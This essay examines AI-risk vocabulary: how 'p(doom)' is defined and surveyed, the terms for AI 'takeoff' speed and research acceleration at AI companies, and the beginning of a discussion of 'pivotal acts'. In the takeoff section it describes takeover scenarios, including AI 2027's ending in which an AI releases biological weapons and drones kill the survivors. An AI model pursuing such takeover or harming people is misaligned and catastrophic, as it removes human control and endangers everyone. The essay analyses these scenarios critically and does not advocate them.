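In probability theory, P(*x*) means the probability of an event *x*, so a person's p(doom) is the probability that person gives to doom, meaning some catastrophe caused by AI. Probability theory requires people to define an event before they ask how probable it is, but the people who share their p(doom)s have never agreed on what doom is. Some of them now want to retire the term.

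### From a skeptic's joke to small talk

Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have used the term first. Around 2009 he began writing "p(DOOM)" mockingly in comments on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to attach explicit probabilities to their beliefs. In 2010 he criticized organizations that asked for donations to save the world from AI. He argued that the people who start such organizations are those with the highest estimates of the danger, and that the organizations then promote a large p(DOOM) because they need money and donors give in proportion to how large they think it is. He concluded that anyone who wanted the true value should ask somebody else. His argument is a reason to discount what such organizations claim, but it would apply just as well if they were right, because the people most alarmed by a real danger would also be the ones to found them.

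A LessWrong reader who later searched for the term found no further uses until late 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization Tyler had made fun of, was then holding a series of written conversations about AI. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah used the term in one of them, probably his exchange with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, which MIRI dates to November 6–14. The log of that exchange, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), also helps explain why such people wanted numbers. The word "plausible" caused them the same trouble that "serious possibility" had caused Sherman Kent's colleagues. In a draft summary, Shah gave Yudkowsky's reply to one hopeful proposal as "plausible, but seems unlikely". Yudkowsky objected that it was not plausible at all. Shah answered that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had earlier ranked the proposal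 among the "more plausible" miracles.

The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public about AI. That December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as a morbid question circulating in the technology business. The next year a rock band named its record label p(doom) Records.

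Most people had still not heard of P(doom) in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that AI researchers routinely make such estimates. Some took his statement for fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Tyler had suspected a charity of the same thing.

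### What the question leaves open

Many people take "doom" to mean that everyone dies. But the author of a LessWrong essay that calls p(doom) a "dumb meme" has met people who think AI might well kill 99.999 percent of humanity and who still put their p(doom) at about zero. They expect the AI to keep a few thousand people alive for science, or to trade with aliens. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of the AI industry, took a less exotic position of this kind. Marcus, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, recalls telling an interviewer that catastrophe seemed likely but outright doom "vanishingly unlikely", because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. (As the title indicates, he later revised the estimate upward.)

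Others include much more, especially if they equate doom with existential catastrophe. If people lived on comfortably in the solar system while AIs took the billions of other galaxies within reach, humanity would have lost most of its potential. By the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, that would be an existential catastrophe, though few people would call it doom. As one forum writer points out, someone can therefore consistently assign a probability of 20 percent to doom and 90 percent or more to existential catastrophe.

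Cohn found strategists using missiles as the reference point, and people discussing AI risk do not always count living people either. By Bostrom's standard, a future can be a catastrophe even if everyone in it lives well. The comparison is not quite fair to Bostrom, because humanity's potential, unlike missiles, consists largely of lives that people could one day live. Still, someone unfamiliar with the term "existential" danger will think of being killed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026, made much the same point in a forum comment, where he argued that the term confuses more than it clarifies outside specialist circles and advised people to name extinction, AI takeover or whatever else they have in mind.

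Academic writing is little more precise. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both those who warn of the danger and those who dismiss it use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction. That would match how most people understand the term, but it would require another name for a future in which humanity survives but permanently loses control.

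P(doom) has no fixed time period either. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, others speak of this century, and the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time. Some people mean the probability of disaster *if* somebody builds an AI that surpasses humans, which doesn't account for when or whether anybody will.

Estimates of P(doom) also differ in which causes they count. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish accidents and misuse, such as a small group making a pathogen with AI's help, from an AI that pursues its own aims. Bengio's figure of about 20 percent, from July 2023, covers both. He started from a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade and a more than 50 percent chance that either the AI itself or people would then turn this ability against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25 percent, so something else must have lowered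 his estimate. Some people also include nuclear war and climate change, whether or not AI is involved.

Finally, a probability of disaster depends on what people do to prevent it. A LessWrong commenter put the chance that any human will be alive in a hundred years at 7 percent, but at 98 percent if all AI research somehow stopped or came under MIRI's control. This person's probability of extinction is 93 percent or 2 percent, depending on an assumption that most people who state a p(doom) don't mention.

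### Two people who both say 20 percent

Suppose that Ruth and Sam, who are invented, are both asked for their p(doom) and both say 20 percent. They have these outcomes in mind:

| Outcome | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 20% | 2% |
| Most people live, but AI rules them for good | 0% | 18% |
| Neither | 80% | 80% |

Ruth thinks extinction is ten times as likely as Sam does. If engineers found a way to guarantee that AI would never kill anyone, though it might still take over, Ruth's p(doom) would fall to zero but Sam's would fall only to 18 percent. Ruth would think the problem was solved, while Sam would think hardly anything had changed. They could not have foreseen this difference from their earlier agreement on p(doom).

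If they had filled in all four blanks, Sam might have said, "If governments do no more than they do now, there is a 2 percent chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone by 2100, and an 18 percent chance that it permanently takes control by then but most people survive." Ruth might have said, "On the same assumption, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies by 2050, most likely because somebody uses AI to make a pathogen." They also fear different causes of disaster, so Ruth will care most about who can get biological advice from an AI, and Sam about what the AI itself is trying to do.

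Even people who agree on the outcome and the date can reach the same p(doom) for different reasons. If doom requires a superhuman AI, p(doom) is the probability that somebody builds one multiplied by the probability of doom once it exists. One person might estimate these at 25 and 80 percent, and another at 80 and 25 percent, which gives both a p(doom) of 20 percent. The first person thinks a superhuman AI would probably kill us but probably won't be built. If one were built tomorrow, this person's p(doom) would rise to 80 percent, while the other's would rise only to 25 percent.

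Real estimates show the same spread. In April 2023 Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave only about 20 percent for an AI takeover and about 20 percent for deaths on the scale of extinction, and these two outcomes partly overlap. A few days later, a newspaper headline put the chance that AI ends in "doom" at 50 percent.

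The ambiguity can also make people who expect the same outcome seem to disagree about it. In an example by the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov, Alice and Bob both expect AI to take control from humanity without killing everyone. Alice calls this doom and says 90 percent. Bob reserves the word for extinction, says 5 percent, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that he expects humanity to stay in charge, but he thinks it will almost certainly lose control and accepts that for the sake of progress. They disagree about whether progress is worth losing control, but because their numbers differ, they argue about something else.

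A speaker can also take advantage of this, intentionally or not. Someone who says in public that p(doom) is low can defend the claim by pointing out how hard it would be to kill everyone, while listeners take it as an assurance that nothing terrible is likely. In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky accused optimists of a similar shift. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, he said, they picture it designing molecular factories, but when asked how safe it would be, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint. He argued that they can keep both pictures only because they describe the AI abstractly. His complaint that abstraction hides the danger resembles Cohn's earlier complaint that it kept the dead out of sight.

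### How surveys ask

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 she asked them how likely an "extremely bad" outcome was, for example human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent, but 48 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent and a quarter said zero, so the median described few of them well. Because critics wondered what people had meant by their answers, she also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

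In the 2023 survey, the median probability of that outcome within the next hundred years was again 5 percent. The mean was 14.4 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. When Grace and her colleagues asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, the median was 10 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause it, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Perhaps naming a cause helped respondents imagine the outcome.

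Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the framing of such questions, and asking about extinction does suggest that it is a real possibility. The word "or" in the question seems to me a worse problem, because Ruth and Sam would both have answered 20 percent. Nobody can tell from the published 5 percent how much of it was for everyone dying.

These answers predate most of what AI systems can currently do. Grace repeated the survey in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In a newer but much smaller survey from February 2026, attendees of an event estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. These respondents presumably already took the subject seriously, and their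 question didn't limit the cause to AI, so one can't conclude that experts have become five times as worried.

People still disagree when the question is more exact. In a forecasting tournament that asked about extinction from AI between 2023 and 2100, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, even after excluding the seven people who answered zero. Better wording would at least show that they disagree about what will happen rather than about what "doom" means.

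### The insiders who want to drop it

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) makes the best-known case against the term. King shares the worry about AI but objects to the term because it is ambiguous, as described above, and because it persuades nobody. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI might kill them odd, and King expects listeners who hear the two together to reject both. People who want AI to advance faster dismiss the number as made up, and the discussion becomes an argument about what probability means. People raised the alarm about nuclear war and asteroids without such a number, so King would rather say something like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

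A commenter replied that people would respond to this sentence by saying that every technology is risky and we are still here, and that one can't answer them without talking about probabilities. Events in 2026 partly support both positions. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. But Axios judged that the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it. Hubinger gave a number and said plainly what it referred to, and his statement was alarming without the word "doom".

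King also objects that p(doom) has become a badge. People celebrate when someone powerful uses the term, and a high figure can mark a person as one of the group. He recalls a Twitter joke that anyone whose figure was too low could now be refused a place in the "cuddle pile" of the effective altruists, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good and treats AI risk as a prominent concern. Yudkowsky similarly complains, in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, that people treat the figure as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping guesses at parties about when human-level AI would arrive, and then they began swapping p(doom)s. He adds that people with the same number may have very different models of the world, that most have no training in expressing beliefs as probabilities, and that forcing an intuition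 into a number may distort it.

He proposes asking people instead for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. This gets at their reasoning better, but commenters soon pointed out that it leaves things unspecified too. They asked whose policy he meant, and whether a policy that left a 10 percent chance of extinction would count as preventing it. The researcher Neel Nanda declines to give a number at all. He told an interviewer that he wasn't confident in his figure and that the custom of asking for one makes such figures seem more important than they are.

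The "dumb meme" essay adds a statistical objection. Suppose people are guessing the number of beans in a jar, and the first writes down 1,000. An expert who would have written 5,000 sees this and, out of modesty, writes 3,000. That may be sensible for the expert, but the average of the two guesses is now 2,000 instead of 3,000, because the first guess has been counted twice. P(doom) estimates have the same problem. In 2024 Hinton gave an estimate of 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's views into account, but said his own impression was more than 50 percent. Anyone who averages the lower figure with the views of the people Hinton was deferring to counts their views twice.

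The essay also points out that a final probability conceals what a person has learned. Its imaginary pessimist, Gloomer, initially puts the odds of extinction at 99 to 1, then studies a promising alignment technique and revises them to 9 to 1. The evidence he found is encouraging, since it was strong enough to divide the odds by eleven, but if he reports only his p(doom) of 90 percent, it sounds like terrible news.

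The essay's last objection is that p(doom) is fatalistic. An observer can sensibly estimate the chance that you will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, but you can simply decide whether to say it. And if one spouse tells the other that they have an 8 percent chance of divorcing within five years, the remark may raise that chance. Similarly, when company or national leaders predict that nobody will slow down, others take this to mean that these leaders don't intend to. Some people give a low p(doom) because they assume that humanity will be careful, and their listeners take the low number as a reason not to be careful.

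Several commenters answered that one person's efforts change the probability by a tiny fraction of a percentage point, so an individual may as well forecast as a bystander would. I find this convincing for a forum commenter, but much less so for the head of a company that builds the systems. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", he is partly predicting his own conduct. Stating the risk as a p(doom) lets a developer sound like a spectator, whereas Cohn's strategists spoke from the position of those who launch the weapons.

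One commenter objected to P(doom) mainly on moral grounds. The commenter argued that many people would be offended by a catchphrase asking for the probability that some ethnic group would be sent to gas chambers within three years, and P(doom) is about the death of that group and every other. The comparison is apt, but it overlooks that the people joking about P(doom) expect to be among the victims. Soldiers and patients also joke about death, and we don't usually conclude that they fail to understand it.

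### What a number gets people to admit

The commenter who made the gas-chamber comparison dislikes the term p(doom) but hesitates to reject it altogether, because it gets cheerful specialists to say how likely they think disaster is. Many clever people who work on AI safety are good company and never mention how bad things look, so an outsider infers that they are optimistic. Some of them in fact think that you and your children will probably be killed. If asked how great the risk is, they say "high", but a climate scientist would say the same about climate change. If asked for a p(doom), they say 70 percent, sometimes after complaining about the question. Cohn reported the opposite effect. Her strategists also talked pleasantly about catastrophe, and becoming fluent in their language made her think less about the dead.

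Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his show *Doom Debates* for their P(doom), concedes that arguing over whether it is 30 or 70 percent would waste time. But he finds that more than a third of his guests don't accept that the probability is between 10 and 90 percent. He claims that the answer provides about one bit, as much information as the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. His estimate is roughly correct. If a third of the guests fall outside the range, learning whether a particular guest does provides −⅓ log₂ ⅓ − ⅔ log₂ ⅔, or about 0.92 bits.

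Shapira's example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball. The debate became much clearer to him once Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90 percent and Ball put his below 0.1 percent, and he thinks their disagreement about policy follows from that difference. It may, although people also choose estimates to suit the policies they already favor. The two estimates are too far apart for any plausible difference in definition to explain the gap. The term is useful for finding out that people hold opposite views, but it works badly for comparing 20 percent with 40, because the definition can easily matter more than the figure.

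*In partial defence of p(doom)* likewise values the figure as a quick way to sort people and as an opening for the question "why?". It suggests asking employees of AI companies for their number. It treats someone who says 80 percent as ready to discuss what to do, and someone who says less than 1 percent as probably unaware of the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways". This is much like the badge King complains of, and it recalls the strategists who took Cohn for ignorant or simple when she avoided their vocabulary. Here, though, people who give a low number still get a conversation, meant to explain "what the situation really is".

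Another defense is that the term is catchy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that it gets people to think about extinction when they would otherwise ignore it. The "dumb meme" essay grants this but replies that there are other ways to raise the subject.

### An exact figure for an undefined event

Outsiders tend to object to the number. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way for people to express the strength of their belief. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts it with the work of John Graunt, who used London's death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before they were six. Nobody can check a p(doom) the way anyone could check Graunt's sums. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points out that even the usual way of giving meaning to a personal probability fails, because it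 relies on the bets a person would accept, and nobody could collect the winnings after an apocalypse. The forecasters who gained most from exact percentages had a record on questions with known answers, which nobody can have for AI doom.

So the exact figures deserve little trust. Most people who state a p(doom) seem to know this, since published answers include ranges such as 5 to 50 percent and 10 to 90 percent. But a rough figure is still informative. An estimate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. If those odds could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true odds lie between 1 to 90 and 10 to 9, or a probability between about 1 and 53 percent. That range is very wide, but it excludes Ball's answer and Tegmark's.

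"Doom" is hardly soothing enough to be an ordinary euphemism, but it is slightly comic. It is surely easier to say over dinner that one's p(doom) is 30 percent than that there is a 30 percent chance of everyone at the table being killed. The strategists' "Kneecap" had the same lightness, and p(doom) may likewise help people keep working with an idea that would otherwise upset them. Nobody has tested whether it also dulls their judgment. One reason to doubt that it does is that the term has drawn frank and frightening answers from people who would not have volunteered them.

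The more serious fault is false precision, which comes more from leaving "doom" undefined than from the number itself. Unlike "I'm worried about AI," which is plainly vague, "My p(doom) is 20 percent" sounds like a measurement, so listeners don't think to ask which disaster the speaker means and imagine their own.

This fault is easier to fix than the one Cohn found, because blunter words would not have changed the strategists' model of limited war. If "doom" were replaced with "AI kills everyone by 2050", some of the answers would change. Christiano's 50 percent would become 20 percent or less, and people who expect a few thousand survivors would have to say what they think happens to everyone else.

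## Takeoff: words for how fast AI improves

A person's p(doom) depends partly on how much warning they expect. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it over twenty years, engineers and governments could correct their mistakes along the way. If it took a week, the precautions in place at the start would have to be enough. People who study AI risk call this transition "takeoff" and have argued about its speed for decades.

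The takeoff metaphor likens an aircraft gathering speed until it leaves the ground to an AI that supposedly gains ability until it surpasses people. The comparison is apt in one respect, because past a certain speed a pilot can no longer stop before the runway ends. It is otherwise rather reassuring, since a trained crew takes off deliberately and the passengers nearly always arrive safely.

### From explosion to takeoff

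The idea of takeoff is older than the metaphor and was first called an "explosion". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he called the event an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good also wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He was undecided about the outcome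 in 1959 and hopeful in 1965, but in both papers he considered what would happen to people as well as to machines.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains the same feedback with a coding assistant. Suppose the assistant does 1 percent of the work on the next AI. That AI arrives slightly sooner and can do 2 percent of the work on its successor. A later one does 50 percent, and an AI that can do anything humans do would do all of it. In a gradual takeoff, each stage speeds up the next one slightly.

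In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI would improve gradually. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI rewriting itself might go from modest ability to overwhelming power very quickly. This was called a "hard takeoff", or "FOOM", a comic-book sound effect for something going up all at once. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many competing projects, as they do in the rest of the economy. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* still lists their debate beside hard takeoff and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself.

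Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted takeoffs by length. AI Impacts summarizes his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). It adds that people seldom specify what would count as takeoff having happened.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test that anyone with economic statistics could apply. By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If a one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

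An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of about 19 percent a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows by 100 percent. The world economy has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, which would double it in about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore means several years of growth at about six times the recent rate, followed by even faster growth.

A "slow" takeoff can happen sooner than a "fast" one. Suppose world output is 100 in 2030. In one scenario, it grows by 19 percent a year to reach 200 in 2034, then doubles to 400 in 2035. In another, it grows by 3 percent a year to reach 134 in 2040, then doubles to about 269 in 2041. The first takeoff is slow and the second is fast, but the first transforms the world years earlier.

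Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore first build an AI slightly short of the most powerful kind, and that AI would already change the world a great deal. He thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. If an AI just short of human ability were about as useful as a chimpanzee, the world would change little until the next step, which would transform it. He found the analogy weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their usefulness to science, whereas companies select their AI systems for usefulness at every stage.

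World output can also accelerate suddenly while AI itself improves steadily, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI's output grows tenfold every year, the rest of world output grows by 3 percent, and AI now accounts for 11 percent of the total. Total output has grown by only about 26 percent over the past four years, because AI's output was tiny for most of that time, but it will grow by 102 percent over the next year. Christiano's test would classify this steady growth as a fast takeoff, because world output doubles within one year without first having doubled over four. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore distinguish "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI improves, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effect on the world grows.

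### Attempts to replace "slow"

The word "slow" has annoyed people in the field for years. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a slow takeoff may well take less calendar time than a fast one, because in a gradual takeoff people use AI to improve AI from early on, while in a sudden one they hardly do so until near the end. The writer had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time, suspected that the term had wasted a great deal of argument on the forum and would mislead policymakers, and offered to bet money that it had real consequences.

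The essay proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The author also found "continuous" and "discontinuous" acceptable, but expected nobody to keep using words with so many syllables. Readers could vote on these and several other pairs. One reader complained that anyone who wants to change a vocabulary should first settle on an option.

Some other objections were more serious. "Smooth" describes the shape of a curve, and a smooth curve can still be very steep. One commenter imagined that superintelligence needs 10³⁴ computing operations and the first AI able to transform the world needs about a third as many. Developers who kept adding computing power after building that first AI might reach superintelligence in a year, without any jump. Another commenter thought that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all suggest that ordinary people would have time to notice what was happening and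 take control of it, though they might not. Cohn made a similar complaint about "limited" nuclear war, but this one comes from an insider and concerns words that other insiders had proposed as improvements.

The speed of a takeoff is hard to distinguish from its date, even with a better adjective such as "gradual". A commenter on *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* objected to that title because one person can expect FOOM next week while another expects a gradual takeoff between 2150 and 2200. The essay's author changed the title.

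The old words remain in use despite the proposed replacements. The "terrible term" essay was written seven years into the dispute, and in September 2026 the economics blogger Noah Smith still introduced an essay on the subject by explaining "fast takeoff" and "FOOM". Some writers do say "smooth" or "gradual", so a newcomer now has to learn several pairs of words for overlapping distinctions. The most useful suggestion in the comments on the "terrible term" essay was to drop the pairs. Since "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, the commenter proposed naming a starting point and an end point and saying how long one expects between them.

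### Where the people are

Cohn found strategists calling an attacker "worse off" because he had fewer missiles left. Sentences about takeoff, similarly, usually describe changes in an AI's ability, the pace of research or world output. A listener can learn that output will double in a year without learning who will get it or whether anyone will be alive to use it.

Christiano's definition ran into this difficulty in the conversations that MIRI held in 2021, when Yudkowsky told him that he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In that future, people may never see the economy double in a year. One could still call the takeoff fast by counting whatever the AI builds afterwards as output, and Yudkowsky was willing to argue on those terms, but it is strange to call this economic growth when everyone is dead.

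The scenarios and forecasts of 2025 and 2026 vary a good deal in whether they describe what happens to people. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. For much of it, an invented company called OpenBrain uses each AI system to speed up research on the next, and a multiplier shows how much faster the research is going. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down, and people survive. In the other, the AI releases biological weapons in 2030, most people die within hours, and drones kill those who are left. *AI 2027* states this openly, although it uses an old military euphemism, "mopped up", for killing the survivors. Since the same acceleration leads to both endings, a reader could not tell from the multiplier which one was coming.

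*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts that automated research will "compress so much progress into a single year" that AI will soon match the best human experts in every field. That sentence mentions humans only as a standard of comparison. *Monday AI Radar 12*, a newsletter from early 2026, says "This is what takeoff feels like" and promises ideas for how humanity can get through what is coming, which at least gives humanity a part in the event. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) calls the acceleration "incredibly dangerous" right after defining it, without yet saying what the danger is.

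Mowshowitz, who had defended p(doom) for making people think about extinction, states the consequence that the others leave readers to infer. The title of Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, doesn't mention extinction, but after estimating how soon AI might take over its own development, he writes that this would be "likely to cause everyone to die", though it might go well.

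Writers have a fair reason to keep the speed and the deaths in separate sentences. People disagree about whether a fast takeoff would kill anyone, and a word that assumed the answer would be useless for discussing the question. The same defense covered Krauthammer's count of missiles, with the same limit. It justifies leaving deaths out of the measurement, but anyone deciding whether the acceleration is welcome still has to consider them.

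A definition of takeoff speed can also take human awareness into account. The LessWrong commenter who wanted explicit start and end points cared most about the time from when senior officials first grasp what is coming to when a group of AI systems could take over the world. Both moments are hard to date, but the time between them is how long governments would have to act, which is why most people would want to know about takeoff speed.

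### Different speeds, different preparations

The best argument for the vocabulary is that it separates futures that call for different plans. Christiano pictured people handling the most powerful AI in a world that weaker AI had already thrown into turmoil, while his opponents pictured a world much like that of 2018 in which one project was about to gain a decisive advantage. In the first case, governments get warnings but may be unable to act on them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers mass unemployment and the unrest it has often led to, and concludes that long-term plans are a much worse bet if they cannot adapt to such upheaval. In the second case, society is calmer, but safeguards have to be ready beforehand. The phrase "AI might become very dangerous" covers both futures, so it would not help anyone choose between these preparations.

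Researchers can also measure part of takeoff, which nobody can do with doom. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined research at Anthropic over eleven weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without that help would have risen to only 1.2 times the old one. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

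Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the details could help competitors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming more difficult. These are ordinary measurement problems, though, and a second team with better access could narrow the range.

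The pace of AI progress could double without an intelligence explosion. Suppose that every improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large. An initial improvement of 1 then produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1 and grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified model, that puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback would add only 11 to 25 percent to the original improvement. METR's assessment appeared six weeks later, and Mowshowitz took it to mean that self-sustaining improvement might be less than a year away. Naam and Mowshowitz disagree enormously about the strength of the feedback, but next year's data will contain evidence of it.

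### "Research acceleration" in company reports

The companies doing this work use other words. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), does not contain the word "takeoff". Its usual term is "RSI", an abbreviation of "recursive self-improvement" that OpenAI never spells out. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed the omission and guessed that RSI was the company's "new AGI". A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. Its sections on inputs, process and outputs cover topics such as the use of AI agents relative to the cost of human labor, lines of code changed and the number of experiments.

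According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. These figures are far more exact than the claim that takeoff has begun, and they describe something that is already happening.

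"Takeoff" describes a rise from human ability to something far beyond it, so anyone who uses the word has at least raised the question of what happens when AI gets there. "Research acceleration" doesn't specify an endpoint, and can describe a 5 percent speedup or a fiftyfold one. It also sounds like an achievement, because faster research usually is one.

"Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has both a tame meaning and a frightening one. EconoTimes explains it as a process in which AI helps speed the development of later AI, which already describes any laboratory whose staff use a coding assistant. Linch defines it as "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration". A company that says it is making progress toward RSI could mean either, which is the double meaning that *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* warned about. The word "improvement" can also mislead, because an AI that gets better at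 research has improved by its makers' standard even if it has become more dangerous to everyone else.

In its September report, OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". It says that it will slow or stop work that poses an unacceptable risk, and describes one such pause in the summer. But the report never says what would happen to people if full RSI were not aligned, so readers have to know already what "not aligned" would mean. OpenAI's chief scientist was more forthcoming about the dangers in a separate essay that weekend. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

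The title of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is plainer than "research acceleration". Anyone can understand it and ask who would then be in charge. Anthropic's evidence, however, measures the same things as OpenAI's. It includes an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain, and a poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI.

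## Pivotal act and other terms for forcibly halting AI projects

Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for what the first group to build an AI system far beyond human ability could do about other groups' AI projects. If AI improves as fast as some forecasters expect, the second group may be only months behind. Even if the first group has solved alignment and its system follows instructions, later groups may not have solved it, which is a serious concern for anyone who thinks that one misaligned system could kill everybody.

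### A difference in a billion years

*Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" originally covered disasters too, since an AI that kills everyone also changes the distant future. This left researchers without a precise word for actions that secure a good future, and by late 2021 they used the term only for good events that decide whether the future goes well or greatly improve the odds that it does.

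The entry explains this with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. Somebody deals cards until a red ace ends the game well or a black ace ends it badly. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". If a black ace means that everyone dies, that one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average. The standard is therefore extremely high, and curing cancer does not meet it either.

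Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch but shouldn't. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant may prefer to write an easier paper about driverless vehicles putting truckers out of work, and argue that it qualifies because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are harder to keep out of an arms race. The narrow definition was meant to prevent such inflated use of the term, but it seems to have worked poorly. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked the term up from context, especially after MIRI published its 2021 conversations, and never read Arbital's entry.

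The definition specifies only how large the effect must be, and sets no limit on what the actor may do or to whom. Some of Arbital's candidates wouldn't force anyone to do anything, such as making people much more intelligent, or copying fifty researchers' minds into computers and running them 10,000 times faster. Another candidate is to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, in "the nice case" with "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage". Cohn's strategists used "collateral damage" to mean dead people. Here it could mean people, property or both, and the entry doesn't specify how much would be acceptable or who would have to accept it.

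### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is much more violent than the definition. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, the example is "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train most AI systems).

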